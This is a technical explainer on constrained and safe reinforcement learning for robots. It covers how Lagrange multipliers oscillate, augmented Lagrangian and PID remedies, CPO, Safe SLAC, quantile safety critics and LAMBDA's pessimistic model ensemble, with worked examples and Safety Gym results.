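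The multiplier of 20 means that the robot gives up reward at a rate of 20 per expected collision avoided, so raising the budget by 0.01 would let it gain 0.2 more reward. If the designer made every reward ten times larger, the multiplier would rise to 200, although the best policy would stay the same. The multiplier also depends on the budget and on what the robot can see. With the 90% camera, it is 148 for budgets below 0.02, about 5.8 between 0.02 and 0.2, and zero above that.

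Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how reward varies with cost in eight Safety Gymnasium tasks by training agents with 25 fixed Lagrange multipliers per task. In one task, tightening the cost budget reduced reward sharply below about 20 but only slightly above it. A method's result at the usual budget of 25 is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform at 10, and Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at several budgets.

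### Why the multiplier oscillates

Suppose the robot at the corner starts with λ = 15 and α = 100, and fully adapts its policy before each update to λ. It drives fast every time, exceeds the budget by 0.1, and λ rises to 25. It then drives slowly every time, stays 0.1 under the budget, and λ returns to 15. This cycle repeats forever. A smaller α keeps λ closer to 20, but the policy still switches between always driving fast and always driving slowly.

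On average over the cycle, the robot drives fast half the time, which is optimal, but no single policy in the cycle does this. A designer who keeps the last policy from training gets one that either hits obstacles at twice the permitted rate or never drives fast.

A neural network changes gradually, so it doesn't flip at once, but gradual change alone does not remove the oscillation. If p follows the gradient of the relaxed objective while λ follows the dual update, then

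dp/dt = 4 − 0.2λ and dλ/dt = α(0.2p − 0.1).

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²p/dt² = −0.04α(p − 0.5).

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction (ignoring the limits at p = 0 and p = 1). The multiplier rises fastest when the cost is highest, and keeps rising until the cost falls back to the budget. By then the multiplier is too high, so the policy becomes more cautious than necessary.

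Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found this quarter-cycle delay in real training runs. Curvature in the reward and cost functions can damp the oscillation somewhat, but the corner has no such damping because both functions are linear in p. Slowing the multiplier down doesn't solve the problem either. Stooke and colleagues point out that the usual convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

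### The augmented Lagrangian

One remedy adds a penalty that responds to an excess immediately. The derivation starts from the jump in the original problem, where a policy's score drops from J(π) to minus infinity as soon as it exceeds the budget. To smooth the jump, add a proximal term, which keeps the new multiplier close to the current one, λₖ. With g = C(π) − d for the excess cost, the objective becomes

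J(π) − λg + (λ − λₖ)² / (2μ),

still minimised over λ ≥ 0. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives −g + (λ − λₖ)/μ = 0, so the new multiplier is

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + μg).

This is the dual update with step size μ. Substituting it back gives the objective that the policy maximises:

- J(π) − λₖg − (μ/2)g², if λₖ + μg ≥ 0;
- J(π) + λₖ²/(2μ), otherwise.

The quadratic term makes the effective weight on cost λₖ + μg, so the weight rises as soon as the policy exceeds the budget. In the second case, the policy is so far below the budget that reducing cost further doesn't improve the objective.

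As and colleagues use this method in their agent, LAMBDA, and increase μ over time. The relaxed objective in their paper has the factor 1/μ, but 1/(2μ) matches their own update rule and penalty. With 1/μ, the multiplier step would be μg/2 and the quadratic term would be μg²/4, each half the size of the one they give.

At the corner, the quadratic term gives the robot a reason to mix. For λₖ = 15 and μ = 100, the policy objective is highest at p = 0.75:

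| Round | Plain update: λ | Probability of driving fast | Augmented Lagrangian: λ | Probability of driving fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 15 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 25 | 0 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 1 | 20 | 0.5 |

In the gradual version, the penalty adds a friction term, −0.04μ × dp/dt, to the spring equation. A larger μ damps the oscillation more, but if μ is too large, the optimisation becomes ill-conditioned, meaning the objective is very steep in some directions and flat in others, which slows learning.

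### The PID Lagrangian

Stooke and colleagues left the policy's objective alone and changed the multiplier update. They treated training as a control problem, like holding a room at a set temperature, and used a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. After each batch of episodes with average cost C, the controller computes

- the current excess, Δ = C − d;
- the accumulated excess, I ← max(0, I + Δ);
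- the latest rise in cost, ∂ = max(0, C − C_prev);
- the multiplier, λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

The integral term is essentially the old dual update. It has to stay, because it is the only term that can hold the price above zero once the cost has settled at the budget. The proportional term responds to the present excess and disappears with it. The derivative term responds to rising cost even before the policy reaches its limit, and the cut-off at zero prevents it from resisting a fall. For illustration, take a budget of 25, an accumulated excess of 100, and the settings K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1:

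| Average cost | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 3.10 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 0 | 1.65 |
| 20 | −0.50 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.60 |

With the integral term alone, the multiplier would barely change when the cost jumped to 35, and it would still be above its starting value after the cost fell to 20.

Stooke and colleagues originally tested their controller in Safety Gym with lidar-like sensors, combining it with PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Under the plain update, cost overshot or oscillated in most environments. A faster integral term removed the oscillations but reduced reward, because the multiplier swung between extremes and left the agent little time to learn the task. Adding a proportional term damped the oscillations while keeping reward high, and in four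 environments it reduced total violations over a wide range of integral settings. On DoggoButton1, where a four-legged robot has to press buttons, adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. These results were the state of the art on Safety Gym in 2020.

Stooke and colleagues also made two design choices that matter for later agents. They trained separate critics for reward and cost, since a single critic for r − λc would be out of date whenever λ changed. They also divided the policy objective by 1 + λ so that a large λ would not cause a destructively large update.

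### How stable are multipliers in practice?

The two remedies are closely related. At the corner, a proportional term adds −0.04K_P × dp/dt to the spring equation, which is the same friction that the quadratic penalty gives when μ = K_P. In *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove a general version of this equivalence for a controller with only proportional and integral terms. The two methods produce the same sequence of solutions for constraints that require an exact value, and converge to the same set of solutions for upper limits such as a cost budget. The proof assumes one gradient step on the policy for each multiplier update. PPO usually takes many, and in that case Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian.

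Later comparisons have been less favourable to PID control than the original experiments. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and a standard Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. On a car navigation task, PID control had a lower mean cost (13.72 against 16.65), but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with about 64 for the standard method.

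Spoor and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 2,480 training runs. They compared a fixed multiplier, the plain dual update and PID control at two cost limits per task, and no method was consistently best. The best method sometimes changed when only the limit changed. Results also varied widely between random seeds, so a method that met the limit on average could still produce individual policies that broke it. They ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need. They tested only one PID setting, with the derivative term switched off, so their results don't rule out better performance with careful tuning.

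Several papers from 2026 try to correct the delay itself. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The plain and PID updates are special cases of this controller, which reduced oscillation in simulation. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) applies the augmented Lagrangian to policies that generate actions by gradually removing noise. These policies met the cost limit on every task tested.

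A delayed multiplier can also waste reward by staying high after the danger has passed. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a condition for recovering that reward. Let u and v be the gradients of reward and cost. With multiplier λ, the policy moves in the direction u − λv. To first order, this leaves the cost unchanged when λ equals κ = u·v/‖v‖². (At the corner, κ = 4 × 0.2/0.2² = 20, the value found earlier.) If the multiplier plus a bound on its delay error is below κ, a small enough step increases reward and uses some of the spare budget without exceeding it. The error bound grows with the change in cost between updates, so the condition is hardest to meet when the cost is changing quickly.

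A single multiplier also weights safety violations equally in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to output a multiplier for each state. Training could then penalize a robot heavily for speeding where an obstacle is likely and lightly elsewhere. But the network can spread a penalty from a hazard to safe states nearby, or lose a penalty that is still needed. Zhang and colleagues reduce these problems by adding a quadratic penalty and training the network to match the multiplier given by the augmented Lagrangian. They report higher reward and better safety than earlier methods. An agent that learns from images would have to feed such a network its latent state, so situations with the same latent state would get the same multiplier.

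### Fixed penalties and constrained policy optimisation

The simplest alternative is to keep λ fixed, which amounts to a penalty in the reward. A fixed penalty cannot oscillate, but Spoor and colleagues found that the right value differs from task to task. Even the right value may not determine how the agent behaves, since every mixture of fast and slow driving at the corner scores the same at λ = 20. The most useful penalty may also change as the agent improves and finds riskier ways to earn reward. In two of the tasks Spoor and colleagues studied, the plain dual update did better than the best fixed λ, which they attribute to the different course that training took.

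Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid a price that builds up over many updates. Their method, CPO, builds the budget into each policy update. From data collected with the current policy πₖ, it estimates the advantage A(s, a), which is how much more reward an action brings than the policy's average action in the same state, and the corresponding cost advantage A_C(s, a). The new policy π then solves

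maximise E[A(s, a)], subject to C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and KL(π ‖ πₖ) ≤ δ,

where C is the discounted cost return and the KL divergence is an average over states. The first constraint predicts the new policy's cost. The second keeps the new policy close to the old one, where the prediction is reliable. At the corner, CPO could start at p = 0.3, raise p until the predicted cost reached 0.1, and stop at p = 0.5.

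Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. This was the first guarantee of its kind to cover neural network policies throughout training, but it can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost return cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the guarantee rules out nothing.

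CPO has not replaced the simpler methods. In *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, Lagrangian methods were the safest overall, though they struggled to earn reward with robot arms. CPO and related methods earned more reward but became less safe in high-dimensional tasks.

### What images and hidden state add

All these methods need an estimate of the policy's cost, and learning from images makes that estimate less accurate. The estimate often comes from a safety critic, which predicts future cost from the latent state. If the critic also supplies the cost for the multiplier update, its errors shift the effective budget. For example, if the budget is 25 and the critic underestimates cost by 20%, the multiplier settles when the predicted cost is 25 and the true cost is 31.25. LAMBDA can have this problem because it updates its multiplier from safety critic values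 along imagined rollouts. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent with a learned world model, and one version updates the multiplier by PID control using the cost of real episodes. The multiplier can then correct for a general underestimate, but the critic may still steer the policy away from the wrong actions.

Lagrangian methods without a world model perform poorly at low cost limits, which Huang and colleagues blame on inaccurate critics. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) also lists biased value estimates as a weakness of off-policy methods, which learn from experience collected by earlier policies. Agents that learn from images often rely on such experience because new interactions are hard to collect.

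Discounting adds another source of error. A policy that incurs a steady cost of 0.025 per step uses its budget of 25 over 1,000 steps, but its discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is only about 2.5. Comparing the critic's output with a limit of 25 would therefore hardly constrain the agent. Even a limit converted to discounted terms is exact only if costs are spread evenly over time.

Measured costs avoid these biases but are noisy when harm is rare. The earlier example policy just meets its budget of 25, with 250 unsafe steps in one episode out of ten on average. A batch of ten episodes has a 35% chance of containing no unsafe steps, in which case the dual update lowers the multiplier. It has a 26% chance of containing two or more bad episodes, which puts the estimated cost at 50 or higher. Proportional and derivative terms pass this noise straight to the policy unless the designer smooths them,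 as Stooke and colleagues did. Smoothing brings back some of the delay.

Learning from images lengthens the delay. After the multiplier changes, the policy has to change, the agent has to collect new episodes, and the critic has to learn their costs. The hazard may also appear in an image many steps before the collision. In the version of SafeDreamer that trains its policy on imagined rollouts, each rollout covers 15 steps, so the critic has to estimate any costs beyond that.

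A multiplier also cannot supply information missing from the latent state. If the robot at the blind corner lost the camera reading from its latent state, the multiplier would rise from about 5.8 to 20 and the reward would fall from 9.42 to 8. The designer might conclude from the agent's caution and high multiplier that the task was dangerous, when the fault was in the representation.

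## How does Safe SLAC learn a safe policy from pixels?

Safe SLAC combines a learned latent state with a Lagrange multiplier. Hogewind and colleagues published it in 2023 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They built it on SLAC, which uses a latent-variable model to supply the state but not to plan ahead. They added a safety critic and a cost head in the model, and changed the policy loss to penalize predicted cost.

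### Three changes to SLAC

The cost head outputs the probability that a step is unsafe, as a Bernoulli distribution. Its inputs are the action and the latent states before and after it. The head only helps train the latent state, and the agent does not use it to choose actions.

The safety critic, Q_c(z, a), estimates the discounted cost that will follow if the agent takes action a in latent state z. For each recorded step, training moves Q_c(zₜ, aₜ) towards

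cₜ + γ Q_c(zₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁),

which is the recorded cost plus the critic's own estimate for the next step, with aₜ₊₁ drawn from the current policy. A collision first raises the estimate for the step on which it happened, and repeated updates then pass the warning back to earlier steps. The critic's errors do not change the latent state, because each loss updates only its own network. The cost head is therefore the only route by which costs influence what the latent state contains.

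The third change concerns the policy. SLAC builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that pays the policy a bonus for staying random. Safe SLAC's policy minimises

E[ α log π(a | z) − Q_r(z, a) + λ Q_c(z, a) ],

where Q_r is the reward critic, λ is the multiplier and α sets the size of the bonus. If the policy could take any shape, the minimum would give each action a probability proportional to exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/α).

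The bonus makes it easier for the multiplier to settle. Without it, the robot at the blind corner switched abruptly from driving fast after an "obstacle" reading to driving slowly once λ passed 5.8. With α = 1, the probability of driving fast after that reading is 1/(1 + exp(0.69λ − 4)), which falls smoothly as λ rises. At λ ≈ 6.1, the robot drives fast after about 45% of "obstacle" readings and 98% of "clear" ones. This uses exactly the budget of 0.1, so the multiplier can settle there. The reward is 9.36, slightly below the optimum of 9.42, because the robot sometimes slows down unnecessarily after a "clear" reading.

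Randomness can also be dangerous in itself. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) recommend setting a low minimum for randomness, or no minimum, when safety is critical, though they still want the agent to explore early in training.

### One training cycle

Training starts with two preparatory stages and then repeats a loop:

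1. The agent takes 60,000 random steps, or 60 episodes, and stores the images, actions, rewards and costs in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience.
2. The latent-variable model trains on this data for 30,000 updates, before the policy learns anything.
3. The agent acts. At each step, the model infers the new latent state from the old one, the last action and the new image, and the policy picks an action. The buffer stores the result.
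4. The multiplier moves up or down according to the cost that the agent has just incurred.
5. The algorithm draws sequences from the buffer and uses them to update the model, both critics and the policy. Then it returns to stage 3.

Without stage 2, the critics would start learning from a latent state whose meaning changed with almost every update. The model also keeps changing during the loop, but the buffer stores images rather than latent states, so the current model can compute new latent states from old experience.

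The robot can act unsafely during the first stage because neither the critic nor the multiplier restrains it. This stage lasts 60 episodes, or 6% of a run of a million steps.

### Why the multiplier follows real costs

The intended rule for the multiplier is the plain dual update, with the cost of a real episode in place of the expected cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Σₜ cₜ − d)),

where η is the learning rate. This amounts to gradient descent on the loss λ(d − Σₜ cₜ). The loss that Hogewind and colleagues print is loose about both sign and brackets. Miranda and Bernardino, in *Distributional Safety Critic for Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic*, adopt the rule and print its loss as λΣₜ cₜ − d. Taken literally, minimising that expression would lower λ whenever the agent incurred any cost, and the budget would have no effect at all. Yang and colleagues print the equivalent loss for their own method with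 the correct sign.

The safety critic could also supply the cost estimate without waiting for an episode to end. But it is trained on the replay buffer, which is full of situations that earlier policies got into. Miranda and Bernardino report that updating the multiplier from the buffer made learning highly unstable and often led to an unsafe policy, and that Hogewind and colleagues had found the same. The cost of a fresh episode reflects the current policy and is in the same undiscounted units as the budget.

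The critic also tends to underestimate cost, which is dangerous. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) note in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* that the policy objective favours these underestimates. A policy that minimises λQ_c tends to choose actions whose cost the critic has put too low. If the multiplier relies on the same critic, it falls when it should rise.

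Yang and colleagues observed what looks like this failure in Safety Gym, using lidar readings instead of images. One version of their method used the critic's estimate of average cost to set the multiplier. On a task where a car has to press buttons, the multiplier quickly became small, even though the final policy had an average cost of 65 against a limit of 25. The algorithm had apparently treated an unsafe policy as safe. Under Safe SLAC's rule, the multiplier would have kept rising.

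Real costs are noisy, though, so the multiplier has to average over many episodes, and the learning rate sets how many. Hogewind and colleagues give two default values for this rate, 2 × 10⁻⁶ in the text and 2 × 10⁻⁴ in the appendix's table of settings. If the rule above ran once per episode and every episode exceeded the budget by 50, then after 1,000 episodes, or a million steps, the multiplier would have risen by 0.1 at the lower rate and by 10 at the higher one. Anyone who reimplements the method from the paper alone would have to try both.

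### Why the policy reads the latent state

Safe SLAC's policy takes the latent state as input instead of the short history that SLAC's policy uses. In Safety Gym, that history omits any hazard that left the camera's view before the history starts, but the latent state can still include the hazard if the model has retained it. Hogewind and colleagues compared the two inputs and found that the latent state worked better, which it had not in SLAC's original tests.

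The drawback is that a single random draw loses information about uncertainty, which Lee and colleagues wanted to avoid. In the blind corner example, suppose the latent state held only one draw from the belief, either "obstacle" or "free". After an "obstacle" reading, the draw would still be "free" 31% of the time. The policy would in effect have a worse camera, because a "free" draw leaves a 9.4% chance of an obstacle, compared with 2.7% after a "clear" reading.

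| Budget | Best reward with the camera reading | Best reward with one draw from the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.42 | 9.36 |
| 0.02 | 8.96 | 6.86 |

With the looser budget the loss is negligible, but with the tighter one most of the benefit of driving fast disappears. Safe SLAC's loss should be smaller because its latent state has 232 numbers and can encode the reading as well as a guess about the obstacle. Still, an agent that acts on single draws is likely to lose the most when the budget is tight.

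### Results on Safety Gym

Hogewind and colleagues trained Safe SLAC on the six SG6 tasks with a budget of 25 and three random seeds per task. They mainly compared it with LAMBDA, which trains its policy on imagined rollouts. They conclude that Safe SLAC is competitive with existing methods in final reward, safety and computation. They present the results for each task as learning curves, without a table of final scores, so Miranda and Bernardino left Safe SLAC out of their numerical comparison.

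That conclusion does not fully hold for three tasks. On PointGoal2, Safe SLAC needed about 40% more samples to match LAMBDA. On PointPush1, where the box blocks the camera, Safe SLAC learned the task poorly. On DoggoGoal1, the four-legged robot exceeded its cost budget.

Doggo is hard to keep safe for reasons that have little to do with the algorithm. Miranda and Bernardino point out that its large body makes contact difficult to avoid and that its camera shakes constantly as it walks. Hogewind and colleagues found that updating the Lagrange multiplier faster lowered Doggo's cost, which suggests that the penalty on cost had been rising too slowly for the length of the run. But the latent state may also lack information about the hazards, because a robot that has lost track of them can still lower its cost by moving less.

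Safe SLAC took 10 hours and 14 minutes to train, compared with 13 hours and 20 minutes for LAMBDA, because it generates no imagined rollouts. On PointGoal2, the extra samples would cancel this saving by multiplying Safe SLAC's training time by 1.4, to about 14 hours and 20 minutes. The better choice also depends on where the agent learns. In a simulator, samples are easy to collect and computing time matters, but on a physical robot each extra sample takes time and risks damage.

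With only three seeds, small differences between the curves mean little.

### Limiting the worst episodes

Safe SLAC's budget limits only the average cost, so it permits a few very costly episodes among many safe ones. Yang and colleagues replace the average with the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, a measure of risk from finance. For a cost return C and a risk level β between 0 and 1,

CVaR_β(C) = E[ C | C ≥ F⁻¹(1 − β) ],

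where F⁻¹(1 − β) is the cost that a fraction β of episodes reach or exceed. At β = 0.1, the CVaR is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. At β = 1 it is the ordinary average. For a policy with 25 unsafe steps in every episode, the CVaR at β = 0.1 is 25. For an erratic policy with 250 in every tenth episode and none in the rest, it is 250.

An ordinary safety critic estimates only the average cost, which isn't enough to calculate the CVaR. A distributional safety critic estimates the whole distribution of possible costs. The simplest version estimates the variance as well as the mean and treats the distribution as Gaussian, which can underestimate the CVaR. The erratic policy's cost has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 75. A Gaussian with those values has a CVaR of about 157 at β = 0.1, but the true CVaR is 250.

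The alternative is to learn quantiles. The network receives a fraction τ along with the state and action, and outputs the cost that the agent will stay below with probability τ. Its training loss gives underestimates a weight of τ and overestimates a weight of 1 − τ. At τ = 0.9, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so the output settles at the cost that 90% of outcomes stay below. Averaging the outputs over random values of τ between 0 and 1 gives the expected cost, and averaging only over values between 1 − β and 1 gives the CVaR.

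Yang and colleagues tested both versions in Safety Gym with lidar readings and a limit of 25, which applied either to the average cost or to the worst half of episodes (β = 0.5). With the limit on the average, the Gaussian version reduces to an ordinary safety critic. The results for PointGoal1 come from ten seeds and 1,000 test episodes:

| Critic | What the limit applies to | Average reward | Average cost | Average cost, worst half |
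|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Average | 23.08 | 40.39 | 61.19 |
| Gaussian | Worst half | 19.50 | 37.23 | 38.29 |
| Quantile | Average | 15.46 | 23.41 | 28.74 |
| Quantile | Worst half | 9.23 | 20.80 | 22.60 |

Only the quantile critic met its limits. Applying the limit to the worst half instead of the average reduced the agent's reward by 40%, although even with the average limit, its cost in the worst half exceeded 25 by less than four. Yang and colleagues also tried β = 0.1 in a simple game where some players retire early, which splits the costs into two clusters. The quantile critic again stayed within its limit, but the Gaussian critic did not.

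The quantile critic also helped when the limit applied only to the average cost, which fell from 40 to 23. But the multiplier in these experiments was based on the critic's estimate, so the critic's accuracy affected both the choice of actions and the multiplier. Safe SLAC sets its multiplier from real episodes, so a better critic would help it less.

### DS-SLAC

Miranda and Bernardino put a quantile critic into Safe SLAC and called the result DS-SLAC (distributional safe SLAC). They kept the latent-variable model and its loss, the warm-up and the rule for the multiplier. They wanted to make the agent averse to bad episodes and to predict costs more accurately so that the agent could balance them against reward more precisely.

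Miranda and Bernardino did not achieve the first aim. DS-SLAC learns the distribution of costs, but its policy loss uses the average over all quantiles, and its multiplier is adjusted using the average cost of real episodes. To limit the CVaR as Yang and colleagues do, the multiplier would have to use the critic's estimates on data from the replay buffer, and Miranda and Bernardino could not make such updates stable. DS-SLAC therefore limits average cost, as Safe SLAC does, and its results don't show whether it protects against rare, very costly episodes.

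They tested it on four tasks with three seeds each. In the table, a reward of 1 equals that of a standard agent trained without a cost limit. The last column gives DS-SLAC's cost above the budget as a share of that agent's cost above the budget. All scores are for a million steps of training. LAMBDA stayed within the budget on all four tasks.

| Task | LAMBDA, reward | DS-SLAC, reward | DS-SLAC, excess cost |
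|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.077 | 1.237 | 0 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.284 | 1.555 | 0 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 5.400 | 0.577 | 0 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.902 | 0.014 | 0.045 |

DS-SLAC did better than LAMBDA on the two easier tasks. On CarGoal1, CPO earned slightly more reward (1.579), but only by exceeding the budget. On the two harder tasks, DS-SLAC fell far behind, and on PointGoal2 it earned almost nothing while still slightly exceeding its budget. Miranda and Bernardino judge from the published curves that Safe SLAC also did much better than DS-SLAC on these two tasks. If so, the quantile critic or some other difference between the implementations made DS-SLAC worse there. They did not run their own code with an ordinary critic, which would have shown whether the quantile critic was responsible.

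They suspect that the critic came to overestimate costs, so that the safety term dominated the policy loss. They suggest this happened because the multiplier learns from fresh episodes while the safety term uses the replay buffer. A uniform overestimate can't be the full explanation, though, because a multiplier that follows real costs would fall until it had compensated. For the problem to last, the critic would have to overestimate some costs more than others, or the multiplier would have to change too slowly to compensate within the run. On PointGoal2, the real cost was also still above the budget, so the updates would not have lowered the multiplier.

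Later work on quantile critics mostly deals with the opposite error, underestimating cost. Li and colleagues pool the quantiles of several cost critics and discard the lowest ones to counteract this. A designer can tune the bias in either direction by changing how many quantiles are discarded. Their agent limits average cost and learns from lidar or other sensor data, without images. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) instead targets the tail of the cost distribution. It trains its reward critics with deliberately noisy updates, but quantile learning proved too delicate for the same noise in the cost critic. The CVaR estimates became inaccurate and the agent broke its constraints.

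A CVaR limit on whole episodes also requires a record of past costs. If one robot has already taken 240 unsafe steps and another in the same place has taken none, ten more would make one of the worst episodes worse for the first robot but barely matter for the second. A critic given only the current state cannot distinguish these histories, so *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) adds a running record of cost to the state. Safe SLAC's latent state is unlikely to keep that record, because past costs do not affect what the camera will show or which steps will be unsafe. A designer could supply the count as an extra input, but only if the robot can detect its own violations while in use.

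## How can an agent be cautious about what its model does not know?

Safe SLAC updates its policy only on situations the robot has actually encountered. Agents that learn from imagined rollouts need fewer real steps, but the safety of their policies is limited by the accuracy of the world model's predictions, which are least reliable where the agent has little data. One remedy is to estimate how uncertain the predictions are and plan for the unfavourable case.

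### How a policy exploits its model

Errors in a world model's predictions stop averaging out once an optimiser chooses among those predictions. Suppose a robot can take any of 100 routes, all with a true cost of 30 against a budget of 25, and the model's cost estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. About 16 routes will then appear to meet the budget, and an optimiser minimising cost will pick the one with the lowest estimate, about 17.5. This is called model exploitation, where training moves the policy towards behaviour that the model rates too favourably.

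In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to lift a box. The policy learned from images, entirely inside a world model built from recordings of the real robot. Some policies earned artificially high returns by exploiting errors in the model or in the learned reward. The group ran these policies on the real robot, added the recordings to the training data and retrained the model. They did this seven times, and the extra recordings made up 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of data. This method is acceptable when an exploit ends in a failed grasp, but if the model fails to predict a collision, the real robot has to collide with something before the new recordings can correct the error.

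Long rollouts make a model easier to exploit because each prediction builds on the errors of the last. In *WoVR* (2026), a study of robot policies trained in a video model, these errors eventually produced imagined successes where the real attempt would have failed. *WoVR* therefore starts some rollouts close to the decisive moments of a task, so that errors build up over fewer steps. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small gaps between predicted and actual returns on a pendulum-like task, probably because its agent looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. But a model can predict the average return well and still fail to predict rare unsafe steps.

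*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that when policies form a continuous range, as neural network policies do, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or all policies score the same. A continuous range allows small changes to a policy, and if one of them raises the policy's true value but lowers its predicted value, the model ranks the original and changed policies in the wrong order. The theorem does not measure how harmful such a mistake is. Under a relaxed definition of exploitability, the paper also derives a planning horizon short enough to rule exploitation out.

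### LAMBDA's five models

LAMBDA (Lagrangian model-based agent) reduces the risk by testing each policy in several models. It targets epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. An agent that has rarely seen gremlins can predict them better after collecting more data, although no amount of data makes a gremlin's random movements predictable. Models that fit the existing data about equally well disagree most where data are scarce.

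To get such models, As and colleagues approximate the posterior p(θ | D), the probability of the model weights θ given the data D. Calculating it exactly is infeasible for a large network, so they use SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian). Gradient descent keeps changing the weights even after the model fits well. SWAG records the weights at intervals, computes their mean and spread, and samples new models from a Gaussian with that mean and spread. LAMBDA records the weights every 200 updates and gradually discounts old records because its dataset keeps changing. It also varies the learning rate in cycles so that the weights cover a wider region. The common alternative, an ensemble of separately trained models, needs more memory and computation.

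Each training update then goes as follows:

1. LAMBDA draws 32 recorded sequences of 50 steps, updates its recurrent state-space model, and infers a latent state for each step.
2. It draws five sets of weights from the SWAG Gaussian.
3. Starting from each of the 1,600 latent states, it runs the current policy for 15 imagined steps in each of the five models.
4. It estimates reward and cost in each model, using critics for everything beyond the 15 steps.
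5. It keeps the highest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate, even if they come from different models.
6. It updates the critics, the policy and the multiplier, using the augmented Lagrangian.

With 100 updates per real episode, this comes to 12 million imagined steps for every episode the robot completes. Step 5 approximates the problem

maximise over π and p: J(π, p), subject to C(π, p′) ≤ d for every plausible model p′,

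where p may be any plausible model. The agent is therefore optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost.

In step 6, the policy learns from gradients that pass back through the model. Each imagined latent state is a predicted mean plus random noise scaled by a predicted width. Once the noise is fixed, the rollout is a differentiable function of the actions, so the algorithm can calculate how steering slightly further left at step 3 of the rollout would change the predicted cost at step 10. This calculation ignores how the changed state would affect the policy's later choices. The gradients make learning efficient, but they can also lead the policy directly to actions whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

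As and colleagues give unsafe steps extra weight when they train the network that predicts cost. These steps are rare, so the network could otherwise learn to predict "safe" every time.

### An example with five estimates

Suppose the five models give these estimates for one policy, with a cost budget of 25:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
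| Reward | 14 | 17 | 15 | 19 | 15 | 16 | 19 |
| Cost | 18 | 22 | 31 | 20 | 19 | 22 | 31 |

An agent that used the averages would treat the policy as safe, because its average cost is 3 under the budget. LAMBDA uses the cost of 31 from model 3, which is 6 over the budget, so its multiplier rises and the policy becomes more cautious. For reward, it uses the estimate of 19 from model 4. A second policy with a reward estimate of 17 in all five models would have a higher average than the first, but LAMBDA would rank the first higher if their costs were equal. Trying the first policy produces data that show whether model 4's estimate was right.

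New data can also make a policy acceptable without changing its behaviour. If further experience narrowed the cost estimates to between 20 and 24, the highest would be within the budget.

The real cost can still exceed the highest of five estimates. If the real environment were a sixth draw from the same posterior, this would happen with probability 1/6. The risk is greater if the posterior is too narrow, which is a concern with SWAG because all its samples come from around a single training run.

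### LAMBDA's results on Safety Gym

As and colleagues trained LAMBDA on the six SG6 tasks with five random seeds. Training lasted one million steps for the three tasks at the top of the table and two million for the others:

| Task | Reward | Average cost (budget 25) | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 0.034 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 0.043 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 0.036 |
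| PointPush1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 0.017 |
| PointButton1 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 0.038 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 0.046 |

LAMBDA was the only agent in the comparison to stay within the cost budget on all six tasks. Relative to a standard agent trained without a cost limit, LAMBDA's average reward was 1.53 and CPO's was 0.70, but that lead comes from one task, DoggoGoal1. On the other five tasks, CPO averaged 0.98 and LAMBDA 0.75. CPO exceeded the budget on all six tasks.

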